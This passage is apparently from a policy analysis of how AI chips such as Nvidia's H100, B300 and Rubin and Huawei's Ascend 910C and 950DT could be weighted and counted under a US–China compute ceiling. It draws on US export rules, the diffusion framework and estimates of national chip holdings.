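The table rates eight chips by their highest TPP. The figures for the American chips come from Nvidia's specifications, except for the 4-bit speeds behind the B300 and Rubin scores, which come from Epoch AI's comparison with Huawei. The 910C figures come from TrendForce. The Ascend 950DT figures come from Lockwood's *Ascend 910*, which took them from a Huawei white paper. The 950DT is the newest Ascend on sale, and TrendForce reported that it would reach Huawei's cloud service in August 2026.

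| Chip | Year | TPP | Weight (H100-equivalents) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 15,824 | 1.00 | 80 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 15,824 | 1.00 | 141 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2024 | 2,368 | 0.15 | 96 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 36,000 | 2.28 | 180 | 8.0 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 54,000 | 3.41 | 288 | 8.0 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 140,000 | 8.85 | 288 | 22 |
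| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2025 | 12,800 | 0.81 | 128 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 2026 | 8,752 | 0.55 | 144 | 4.0 |

The Huawei weights are less certain than their two decimal places suggest. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, converts Huawei's production into H200s by TPP, and its totals imply a weight of about 0.76 for the 910C. The name "950DT" also covers chips of different speeds. Lockwood lists versions with 36, 32 or 28 main processing cores, and the table shows the fastest. An eight-chip Huawei server performs 3,400 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 425 trillion per chip, which gives each of its 950DTs a TPP of 6,800 and a weight of 0.43. A treaty that set a single weight for the 950DT would be wrong by more than a tenth for at least one version.

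Makers' ratings can also be too high. Huawei rated its 910B 80 trillion operations a second above its predecessor, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that only 75 per cent of the increase came from better hardware.

### How number length changes the ranking

The 950DT is newer than the 910C but has a TPP about a third lower. Epoch AI explains that Huawei shrank the two main dies from about 665 square millimetres each to about 400, probably because a Chinese factory can make small dies with fewer defects. However, the 950DT can compute with 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point numbers, which the 910C's hardware does not support.

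Shorter numbers are less precise, but they take up less memory and a chip can process more of them at once. Many models run well on them. The 950DT performs 2,007 trillion 4-bit operations a second, two and a half times as many as the 910C manages at 16 bits. TPP multiplies operations per second by the number of bits, so the shorter length offsets the higher speed. If chips were rated only by operations per second at their fastest setting, the 950DT would slightly beat the H100, and its weight would be 1.01 instead of 0.55.

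Chips also gain different amounts from using shorter numbers. The table gives the weights four chips would have if the treaty counted only operations on numbers of one length, with the H100's TPP still as the unit.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 2.28 | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| B300 | 2.28 | 2.28 | 3.41 |
| Rubin | 4.04 | 8.85 | 8.85 |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

The B300 outranks the B200 only at 4 bits. Rubin rates as about seven 950DTs at 16 bits but 17 at 8 or 4 bits, because Nvidia made most of its improvement in low-precision arithmetic. A treaty that used the highest TPP would let Nvidia's engineers decide which of these ratios applied.

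The value of an "H100-equivalent" depends on how chips are rated. Epoch AI divides a chip's 8-bit speed by the H100's, but uses 16-bit speeds for the 910C. This method gives the B300 a weight of about 2.3, while dividing its highest TPP by the H100's gives 3.4. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites, which means seven B300s by the first method and four by the second.

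Until 2006, American officials rated whole computers with a formula that included operations on short numbers. Its replacement counted only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more. That suited the scientific simulations that concerned officials then, but it would be useless for AI, which has moved toward shorter numbers.

### What memory adds

The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, but the H200 has 76 per cent more memory and can read it 43 per cent faster. This matters much more for some tasks than for others.

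A language model answers a question in two stages. It first processes the whole question at once, which is called *prefill* and keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. It then produces the answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, which is called *decode*. For each new token, the chip must reread the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the model, from memory.

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored as 8-bit numbers, fills 70 GB. An H100 needs about 21 milliseconds to read it, which limits a single user to about 48 tokens a second. The arithmetic for each token, about 140 billion operations, would take the H100 only 0.07 milliseconds. The H100 has almost seven times the TPP of the H20, which needs about half a millisecond for the same arithmetic. But the H20 can read the model in 17.5 milliseconds, so it serves this user faster, at 57 tokens a second.

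The H20's advantage shrinks as the number of users grows, because a chip can read the model once and produce a token for each user. The H20 reaches the limit of its arithmetic speed at about 37 simultaneous users, when it produces roughly 2,100 tokens a second in total. The H100 reaches its limit at about 295 users and about 14,000 tokens a second. In practice the chip must also store and read each user's conversation, so memory matters more than in this calculation. With the model loaded, an H100 has 10 GB left for conversations, an H20 has 26 GB and an H200 has 71 GB.

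Huawei's Atlas 350 card is the reverse of the H20, with a high TPP of 6,800 but memory bandwidth of only 1.4 TB/s. It uses the 950PR, a version of the 950 that Huawei designed for prefill. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator*, Huawei claims that the card has 2.8 times the performance of the H20, which is close to the ratio of their TPPs. But a report cited by TrendForce put its advantage in generating images and other media at no more than 60 per cent. In decode for a single user, which depends on bandwidth, it should be only about a third as fast as the H20.

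### Chips designed to fit under a threshold

Nvidia developed the H800 and the H20 for the Chinese market, and each shows what the American rules of the time failed to measure.

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it exceeded both a score of 4,800 on an earlier version of TPP and an *interconnect bandwidth* (the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips) of 600 gigabytes a second. The H100 exceeded both limits. For the H800, Nvidia reduced the speed of the main chip-to-chip links from 900 gigabytes a second to 400 and left the arithmetic speed unchanged. The H800's score was more than three times the limit, but the chip was legal to sell because its interconnect bandwidth was below the limit. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model.

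The agency replaced this rule with one that took effect on 16 November 2023, according to the National Law Review (2023). Export Compliance Daily, a trade newsletter, quoted the agency as wanting to cover chips below the old limits that were "still useful for training advanced AI". The new rule dropped the interconnect limit and restricted any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, including the H800.

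It also introduced *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's dies in square millimetres. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that this was to stop buyers combining many small chips into the equivalent of one restricted chip. Suppose a designer divides an 814-square-millimetre H100 into four equal chips. Each has a TPP of 3,956, below the limit of 4,800, but its performance density is still 19.4. The rule also restricts chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92, so it restricts all four. A treaty based on a weighted total wouldn't need this second measure, because the four chips would still add up to 15,824.

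Looser controls apply to chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and to chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's H20 falls into neither group. Its TPP of 2,368 is 1.3 per cent below the first group's minimum, and if its die is the same size as the H100's, its density is 2.9, below the second group's minimum. The rule set no limit on memory or on links between chips, so Nvidia gave the H20 more memory and higher memory bandwidth than the H100 and kept the full 900 gigabytes a second between chips. In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for the H20 anyway, because of its memory and interconnect bandwidth.

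A treaty that weighted chips by TPP would have the same gap. Under a ceiling of 1,000 H100-equivalents, a country could hold 1,000 H100s or about 6,680 H20s. The H20s would have the same total arithmetic speed but eight times the memory bandwidth.

American officials have since begun combining measures. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets exporters seek case-by-case approval to sell a chip to China if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. In 2022 a chip was exempt from control if it was below either of two limits, so Nvidia had to change only one feature. Under the new policy, a chip must be below both limits to qualify for case-by-case review. The H200 qualifies, but a B200 with slower memory would not, because its TPP would still be too high.

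### Rated speed and delivered speed

TPP measures what a chip could do if its arithmetic units never waited. In practice they wait for data from memory and other chips, and software determines how long. The fraction of rated speed that a system achieves is its *utilisation*.

Meta reported in 2024 that it trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s at 38 to 43 per cent of their rated 16-bit speed. Huawei reported in 2025 that it reached more than 50 per cent on about 8,000 Ascend chips, training a model that used all its parameters for every token. It reached 30 per cent on about 6,000 chips with a model that used only some of its parameters for each token, which is harder to train efficiently. These are the companies' own figures for different models, so they are a poor basis for ranking the hardware. If an H100 achieved 40 per cent and the 910C matched Huawei's results, the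 910C's weight would be between 0.6 and 1.0, depending on the model, instead of 0.81.

Outsiders have had a worse experience with Ascend chips. Epoch AI describes Huawei's software as far less mature than Nvidia's and recounts that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips. Even with help from Huawei's engineers, DeepSeek could not complete a training run, so the chips' delivered performance for that project was close to zero at the time. DeepSeek then went back to Nvidia.

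The same chip can run several times faster with different software. Epoch AI cites tests of one Nvidia rack, the GB300 NVL72, in which each chip produced 1,920 tokens a second with one program for running models and 9,228 with another, at about the same speed for each user. A treaty therefore could not assign that rack a single delivered speed. Owners would also have a reason to submit chips for testing with mediocre software, because a low result would allow them to keep more chips.

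The links between chips affect the result too. Each of the 72 chips in Nvidia's rack can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others, but only 100 to chips outside it. Huawei's CloudMatrix system joins 384 of its 910Cs at 400 gigabytes a second each. By TPP, a CloudMatrix is worth about 311 H100s, compared with 246 for a rack of 72 B300s, so Huawei can outscore Nvidia by joining more than five times as many chips. Huawei's next system connects 8,192 chips. Huawei advertises a link speed of 2,000 gigabytes a second for each chip, which Epoch AI takes to mean 1,000 in each direction. This is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, and data sent between distant chips may travel more slowly if they have to share congested links. Huawei has not published the figures that would show how large this slowdown is.

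American export controls once accounted for delivered speed. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old rating did not distinguish *vector* machines, specialised computers of greater military interest, from computers built with ordinary microprocessors. The new formula multiplied peak speed by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others, to reflect the share of peak speed they achieved in practice. Two fixed factors were workable because they described broad types of machine. Separate factors for Nvidia and Huawei would be much more contentious, and would go out of date as Huawei's software improved.

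Rated speed therefore seems a better basis for a treaty, although it reflects a chip's performance on real work less well. A laboratory can check it by running simple multiplications, and it doesn't change when software improves. The 2026 export rule already requires independent laboratories to confirm a chip's TPP, memory capacity, memory bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth, using samples from each shipment.

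### Weights for training and for running models

Training a large model involves processing many pieces of text at once, so arithmetic speed matters most. A weight for a limit on training should be based on speed at the number lengths developers train with, which are now mainly 16 and 8 bits. The 8-bit speed, without sparsity, is a reasonable choice. Using the highest TPP instead would overrate the B300 by half, because that figure comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which is more useful for running models.

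For a limit on running models, memory bandwidth is a better single measure, at least for the decode stage. The table compares the two sets of weights, with the H100 set to 1 in each. The 910C's training weight uses its 16-bit speed.

| Chip | Training weight (8-bit speed) | Running weight (memory bandwidth) |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| H200 | 1.00 | 1.43 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 1.19 |
| B200 | 2.28 | 2.39 |
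| B300 | 2.28 | 2.39 |
| Rubin | 8.85 | 6.57 |
| Ascend 910C | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.52 | 1.19 |

A Rubin counts as seventeen 950DTs under the training weights in the first column, and as five and a half under the weights in the second. If both countries had the same ceiling, China would do better with the training weights, because it could hold more of its own chips for each Rubin in the United States. The choice of weights also changes how whole industries compare. Epoch AI projects that Huawei, if it had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, would produce about 1 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028, but 3.2 per cent as much memory bandwidth.

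If accelerators were rated only by memory bandwidth, manufacturers could combine a great deal of arithmetic capacity with slow memory and still get a low rating. Owners could then use those chips for prefill and other chips for decode. Epoch AI suggests that American AI companies may already be dividing the work this way, using Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 for prefill.

The distinction between training and running models is also becoming less clear. In *reinforcement learning*, a model generates many attempts at a problem and the developer trains it on the successful ones. Generating the attempts is the same work as answering users, so a developer could do it on H20s and keep its faster chips for the rest of the training. A training limit that counted each H20 as 0.15 of an H100 would leave out much of what those chips contributed.

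## Compute limits already written in weighted units

Several limits on AI chips already use a single weight, although no single weight suits both training and running models. Scher and colleagues wrote theirs in H100-equivalents, and the US government has written three in total processing performance (TPP) since January 2025.

### Sixteen H100-equivalents

Scher and colleagues would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a small company could still own a useful cluster without admitting inspectors. The limit applies to each cluster and sets no national total, so the United States and China could each keep many chips as long as inspectors could check what the large clusters were doing.

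Operations per second suit this limit because the draft's other main limits are in operations, and a cluster's speed determines how long it takes to reach them. The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. At half their rated 16-bit speed, 16 H100s perform about 7.9 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. They would reach 10²² FLOP in about 15 days and 10²⁴ in about four years, or in half that time with 8-bit arithmetic. The cluster limit therefore makes prohibited runs impractical but does little to stop unapproved runs near 10²² FLOP, which an owner could finish unobserved in about two weeks.

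A limit on speed alone would leave the gap that Nvidia used with the H20. Under it, an owner could keep 106 H20s, which together have about eight times the memory of 16 H100s. A second limit, on memory, would close that gap. If it were set at the memory of 16 H100s (1,280 GB), an owner could keep only 13 H20s.

The memory test would affect Chinese and American chips differently. Under the speed test alone, an owner could keep 28 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs or one Nvidia Rubin. Under the memory test alone, the owner could keep eight 950DTs or four Rubins. A cluster has to pass both tests, so adding the memory test would cut the limit from 28 950DTs to eight and leave the limit for Rubins at one. There are good technical reasons for measuring memory, but Chinese negotiators would probably notice the unequal effect.

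### Country quotas in the diffusion framework

The Biden administration's Framework for AI Diffusion, published in January 2025, came closer to a treaty ceiling because it set totals for whole countries. *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), by the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed, describes it as a global rationing system with three groups. Close American partners had almost unrestricted access to advanced chips, and countries under an American arms embargo, including China, had no access. Dozens of countries in between, such as India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, each had a cap on the cumulative TPP their companies could import.

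The cap was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. A country could use it for about 50,000 H100s, 22,000 B200s or any mixture with the same total TPP. This is the simplest form of the weighted formula, with TPP as the weight. The framework weighted chips but counted countries equally, so India, with about 1.4 billion people, had the same cap as Israel, with about 10 million.

The exceptions were large enough to matter more than the weights. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that exporters could send each recipient up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. These sales did not count towards the country's cap, so 30 such recipients could have imported more in one year than the cap allowed in three. A company could also apply to become a validated end user, which required it to meet American security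 and compliance conditions. According to Hughes Hubbard & Reed, one that succeeded could import more than six times the TPP otherwise allowed to its entire country.

The quotas were never tested in practice. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the framework, according to Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025), but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the framework, including its country groups, in November 2026. The framework shows that officials can draft a national ceiling in weighted units, but not how importers would have responded to one.

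### The 50 per cent cap on exports to China

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule on exports to China, an exporter seeking case-by-case review must show that the total TPP it sends to China and Macau is no more than 50 per cent of the total TPP shipped to American customers "for the same advanced computing commodities". The comparison covers the whole period since the chip first went on sale in the United States.

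This looks like a weighted limit, but it works as a plain count, as the limit on Iran's IR-1 centrifuges did, because every chip in the comparison has the same weight. If American customers have received n(US) chips and Chinese customers n(China), each with a TPP of w, then w cancels from w × n(China) ≤ 0.5 × w × n(US), which leaves

n(China) ≤ 0.5 × n(US)

If American customers have bought 200,000 H200s, the exporter can send 100,000 to China, and it could still send 100,000 if the H200's TPP were ten times as high. The bureau's introduction to the rule states the condition as a share of "total product shipped" and does not mention TPP there.

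The weight would matter if the rule compared different chips. If American customers had also bought a million B300s, each with a TPP of 54,000, and the cap were half the combined TPP of American purchases, the exporter could send China about 1.8 million H200s, 18 times as many as when each product is counted separately. Separate counting makes the rule much stricter because American purchases of newer chips do not raise the allowance for older ones, and the Chinese allowance for H200s stops growing if American buyers stop ordering them.

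The rule identifies a product by its TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power consumption. An exporter must also explain any change to a model's specifications since its launch. This blocks the method that Nvidia used with the H800 and H20, because a chip designed only for China has no American sales, and its export limit, set at half of those sales, would be zero.

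TPP affects which chips qualify, since only those below 21,000 can receive case-by-case review. So the rule works much like the CFE Treaty's limit on tanks, with a technical threshold for entering the category and equal counting inside it. The bureau wrote that the conditions were meant to keep the destination country's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, but the 50 per cent cap limits only sales of each product and doesn't count chips the country already has or makes itself.

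### A threshold for rented computing

The November 2026 rule does add different kinds of chips together. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the data centre gives access to more than 12 million *aggregate TPP* to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or certain other countries. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' TPP values. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, converts the threshold to roughly 760 H100s.

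A data centre could reach the same total with far fewer of the latest chips. One rack of 72 Rubins has about 10.1 million TPP, so a Chinese customer could rent one rack but not two. The customer could rent three racks of 72 B300s each, but not four. Four would stay below the threshold if the rule used the B300's 8-bit score instead of its 4-bit score.

The table converts the four weighted limits into whole chips, using the TPP scores given earlier. It leaves out the 50 per cent cap because that cap has no fixed total to convert.

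| Limit | Applies to | H100s | B300s | Rubins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, 16 H100-equivalents | One unmonitored cluster | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| November 2026 rule, 12 million TPP | Chinese and other restricted companies' access at one data centre or linked group | 758 | 222 | 85 |
| Diffusion framework, 26.9 million TPP | One recipient in one year, without a licence | 1,699 | 498 | 192 |
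| Diffusion framework, 790 million TPP | One country, 2025 to 2027 | 49,924 | 14,629 | 5,642 |

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the November threshold is less than half the amount that the diffusion framework let a single recipient import each year without a licence. Because the threshold applies to access rather than ownership, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to a Chinese company without authorisation, but a centre with only 1,000 would need authorisation to let the same company use them all.

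Access is harder to add up than equipment. Suppose three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s from the same data centre. Each has access to about 4.7 million TPP, well below the threshold, but together they have 14.2 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the rule leaves unclear whether the operator must combine the three totals. The rule is clearer about operators who divide one customer's chips among several buildings. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that data centres count together if a network lets them work as a single pool.

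Some controlled chips do not count either. Suppliers must report computing that a data centre provides exclusively for *commercial recommender systems*, which rank or suggest products and content, but they need no licence for it. In effect, an H100 has a weight of zero when it selects videos and 15,824 when it trains a language model. The owner can move a chip from the first use to the second with new software, so the exemption depends on knowing how people use the chip. ChinaTalk quotes Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, who warns that a broad reading of the exemption could create "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". It notes that DayOne, which runs the two largest data centres at Johor in Malaysia, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance.

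ChinaTalk estimates that chips rented abroad make up about a fifth of China's total computing supply and a third of what it can use to train its most advanced models. It puts that third at roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, though it calls its figures illustrative. The rule's effect on this supply depends heavily on enforcement. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain licences, and the bureau has published no specific factors for deciding whether to grant them.

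### Why these rules are a limited precedent

The American rules show that a government can write a weighted total into law and expect companies to calculate it. Under the November rule, suppliers that use an exemption for American-owned customers in five countries must file monthly reports giving the name, TPP and quantity of the chips they ship, which is much the same information that anyone counting chips under a treaty would need.

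The United States, however, set the weights by itself. It did not have to persuade China that an H200 should score 15,824, and it could change the system whenever its policy changed. It replaced the interconnect test in 2023, added memory bandwidth in 2026 and abandoned the country quotas before they had restricted anyone. The laboratories that confirm the ratings of chips bound for China must also have their headquarters in the United States. A rival that had agreed to reduce its stock of chips would probably not accept ratings that the other side could revise and check by itself.

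Domestic law has been a more immediate constraint. WilmerHale reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security previously advised that providing computing power was outside its export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. A bill to expand the bureau's authority over remote access has not become law, so the legal basis for parts of the November rule is uncertain. Courts or Congress can settle this dispute between American companies and their government without China's involvement.

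A treaty would also reverse the American interest in how chips are weighted. Under export controls, a high score for an Nvidia chip makes it harder for China to buy or rent, which is usually what American officials want. Under equal ceilings on each country's holdings, the same score would reduce how many Nvidia chips the United States could keep. By highest TPP, one Rubin counts as 16 of Huawei's 950DTs. American negotiators might then prefer a different measure, and Chinese negotiators might come to support TPP. The US government's use of the formula in its own rules is therefore weak evidence that it would accept the formula in a treaty.

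Enforcement also differs. The United States can refuse to supply a data centre that exceeds its threshold, and this threat works because the operator wants American technology. It would be much less effective against a country that exceeded a treaty ceiling with chips from its own factories.

### What the United States and China have discussed

The two governments have a forum where they could discuss such a ceiling, but public accounts up to early December 2026 mention no talks about limiting compute. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in September, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The main difference is that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence".

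Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a slightly fuller agenda in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also described prompt warnings about serious incidents. None of these requires either country to count its chips. The private agenda may have been wider, but experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the talks to cover comprehensive AI governance. McGuire said the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

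Bessent's department also helped write the November rule on rented computing, which the government announced within a week of his remarks. The United States was therefore tightening its own weighted limit on Chinese companies while its talks with China covered warnings and testing. China might one day want to trade acceptance of a mutual limit for relief from that one, but it would first have to be willing to discuss a ceiling on its own chips.

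## One chip, one unit in a US–China limit

Suppose the United States and China agreed to a ceiling of one million accelerators each, with every chip counted as one. China fills its ceiling with Huawei's Ascend 910C, and the United States fills its ceiling with Nvidia's B200. CNAS's conversion implies a weight of about 0.76 for the 910C, so China would have the computing power of about 760,000 H100s. The B200 has a weight of 2.28, so the United States would have the equivalent of 2.28 million H100s, three times as much.

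If the ceiling is instead one million H100-equivalents each, the two countries have equal computing power but different numbers of chips. China may hold about 1.3 million 910Cs (1,000,000/0.76) and the United States about 440,000 B200s (1,000,000/2.28).

### The same sum with newer chips

The table repeats the calculation with the newest chip on each side, Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Nvidia's Rubin, using their highest TPP.

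| Chips | H100-equivalents, if each side has one million chips | US advantage | Chips, if each side has one million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910C and B200 | China 760,000; US 2,280,000 | 3 times | China 1,316,000; US 439,000 |
| 950DT and Rubin | China 550,000; US 8,850,000 | 16 times | China 1,818,000; US 113,000 |

The threefold gap in the first row is fairly reliable. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* gives the same ratio. According to McGuire's *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed at 0.6 of an H100. Counting it at that value would make the ratio 3.8.

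The second row describes fleets that neither country has yet. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026. Huawei planned the 950DT for the last quarter of the year. The chips the two companies are making in 2026 fall between the two rows. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia 5.9 million, with that of 23 million H100s. The average Nvidia chip therefore has 6.6 times the computing power of the average Huawei chip.

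Forecasts of Huawei's output for 2026 vary widely. CNAS used a forecast of 300,000 910Cs from the research firm SemiAnalysis, while McGuire, who wants to keep American export controls, included a deliberately generous scenario of two million chips. The forecasts differ much less on Huawei's computing power relative to Nvidia's, which is 4 or 5 per cent in McGuire's generous scenario and 6 per cent at the top of Epoch AI's range.

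### What the two countries hold

Published totals could easily mislead a negotiator, because many are in H100-equivalents rather than numbers of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's data as showing 20.2 million "frontier AI chips" worldwide, including 1.12 million in Chinese hands. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) says that Google has about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. That puts the world total at about 20 million H100-equivalents, so both of the cited figures must be in that unit.

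ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes a table of China's chips by type, so they can be added up either by counting each chip equally or by weighting chips by capability. The table covers legal imports and Chinese-made chips.

| Chips in China | Number | H100-equivalents | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 | 0.15 |
| Other legal imports | 471,000 | 239,000 | 0.51 |
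| Huawei 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 | 0.77 |
| Huawei 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 | 0.34 |
| Other Chinese makers | 1,195,000 | 204,000 | 0.17 |
| Total | 4,411,000 | 1,367,000 | 0.31 |

Epoch AI's figure of 1.12 million chips covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei. ChinaTalk lists about 3.2 million chips from the same three companies. A treaty that used 1.12 million as its starting count would leave out almost two-thirds of the chips on ChinaTalk's list.

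With a ceiling of one million chips, China would have to give up 77 per cent of the chips in the table. It would keep the strongest, mainly its 910Cs and the H800s it bought before 2024, and would lose only about half its computing power. The H20s would all go, because each counts as a full chip towards the ceiling but adds 0.15 to China's computing power. That weight understates the loss, since the H20 is good at running models.

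The United States would lose much more than China. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, or at least 14 million H100-equivalents. If the United States kept one million B200s, it would have 2.28 million H100-equivalents, a cut of at least 84 per cent. A ceiling of one million H100-equivalents would cut American computing power by at least 93 per cent and China's by 27 per cent.

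One million is a very low ceiling by American standards. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, this is 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Colossus 2 would therefore have almost 1.2 million H100-equivalents, more than the weighted ceiling would allow the whole United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading machine of 2030 will contain two million chips if past trends continue.

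The starting positions also depend on which chips count as Chinese. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power, excluding smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. According to its analysis of customs records and domestic production, about 10 per cent of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China. ChinaTalk includes smuggled and rented chips and estimates the Chinese total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents (90 per cent range 1.8 million to 4.8 million), about 14 per cent of Epoch AI's world total.

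Rented chips are the largest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's estimate, which puts them at about one million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. A treaty would have to decide whether a chip located in Malaysia, owned by an American company and rented by a Chinese one counts against the United States, China or neither. That decision could matter as much as the weights. ChinaTalk reports that in the first ten months of 2026, data centres in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam whose tenants are probably Chinese added about 700,000 H100-equivalents. That is 70 per cent of the weighted ceiling in this example.

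### Who gains

If both countries are at the ceiling, equal counting favours the United States and weighting favours China. But either rule would improve China's relative position compared with having no treaty. On the figures above, the United States now has at least ten times as much computing power as China. A ceiling of one million chips would reduce that to about three times, and a ceiling of one million H100-equivalents would remove the gap. Even under equal counting, the United States would give up most of its lead, so it would need another reason to sign, such as a wish to slow AI development everywhere.

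A much higher ceiling would put pressure only on the United States. If each country could have 10 million H100-equivalents, the United States would have to make cuts at once. China, starting from 1.4 million and adding Huawei's 880,000 a year, would take almost ten years to reach the limit. The equal limit would allow China more chips than it could yet obtain, and that allowance would be worth more to China if its factories improved or Washington relaxed its export controls.

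Equal counting would also make American chips more valuable to China. A country at its ceiling can add computing power only by replacing weak chips with stronger ones, and a B200 has three times the computing power of a 910C. CNAS calculated in January 2026 that the new American export rule could let China buy up to 850,000 H200s. If China filled its ceiling with those and 150,000 910Cs, it would have 964,000 H100-equivalents instead of the 760,000 it would have with 910Cs alone. China might reasonably argue that chips should count equally only if both countries can buy the same ones. If the United States agreed, it would lose the advantage that made equal counting attractive to it.

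Under a weighted limit, China would pay more than the United States for the same computing power. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and an Nvidia B300 about $40,000. At the TPP weights, one million H100-equivalents would cost China about $36 billion in 950DTs and the United States about $12 billion in B300s. China would also need more buildings and electricity.

If Chinese chips became as good as American ones, the two rules would produce the same balance, and if they became better, each country would have reason to prefer the other rule. Epoch AI notes that one Chinese chip, the BR100, was allegedly the fastest on the market when it came out. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030, because Huawei's manufacturer can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area.

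The gap that lag produces depends on how fast chips improve. The weight of Nvidia's best chip rose from 1 in 2022 to 8.85 in 2026, or about 72 per cent a year. On 16-bit numbers alone, it rose to 4.04, or 42 per cent a year. At those rates, a lag of three to four years makes the leader's chips three to nine times as fast. If progress slowed to 10 per cent a year, the same lag would leave a gap of less than 1.5 times, and the choice between the rules would matter much less even though Huawei would still be behind.

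### How a fixed count loosens

A ceiling on the number of chips permits more computing power each time a faster chip appears. If a country holds N chips, the best chip has a weight of w when the treaty starts, and the best chip improves by a fraction g each year, then the computing power the country can have after t years is

C = N × w × (1 + g)ᵗ

A country that starts with one million B200s has 2.28 million H100-equivalents. After five years, it could have 13 million if chips improve by 42 per cent a year, or 34 million if they improve by 72 per cent. To hold computing power constant, the parties would have to lower the ceiling on the number of chips by 30 per cent a year in the first case and 42 per cent in the second.

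The formula assumes that owners always have the newest chips. In practice they would replace their chips gradually. If they replaced a quarter of them each year, the fleet's average would eventually trail the newest chip by a little over a year, but it would grow just as fast.

A treaty that counted chips would miss growth in computing power that came from a shift to more powerful chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU accelerators, shipped about 65 per cent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The total computing power of the TPUs shipped rose more, doubling, because a larger share were of a more powerful type. The average TPU was thus about 21 per cent more powerful than in the previous quarter. One quarter's change in the mix does not establish a long-term rate.

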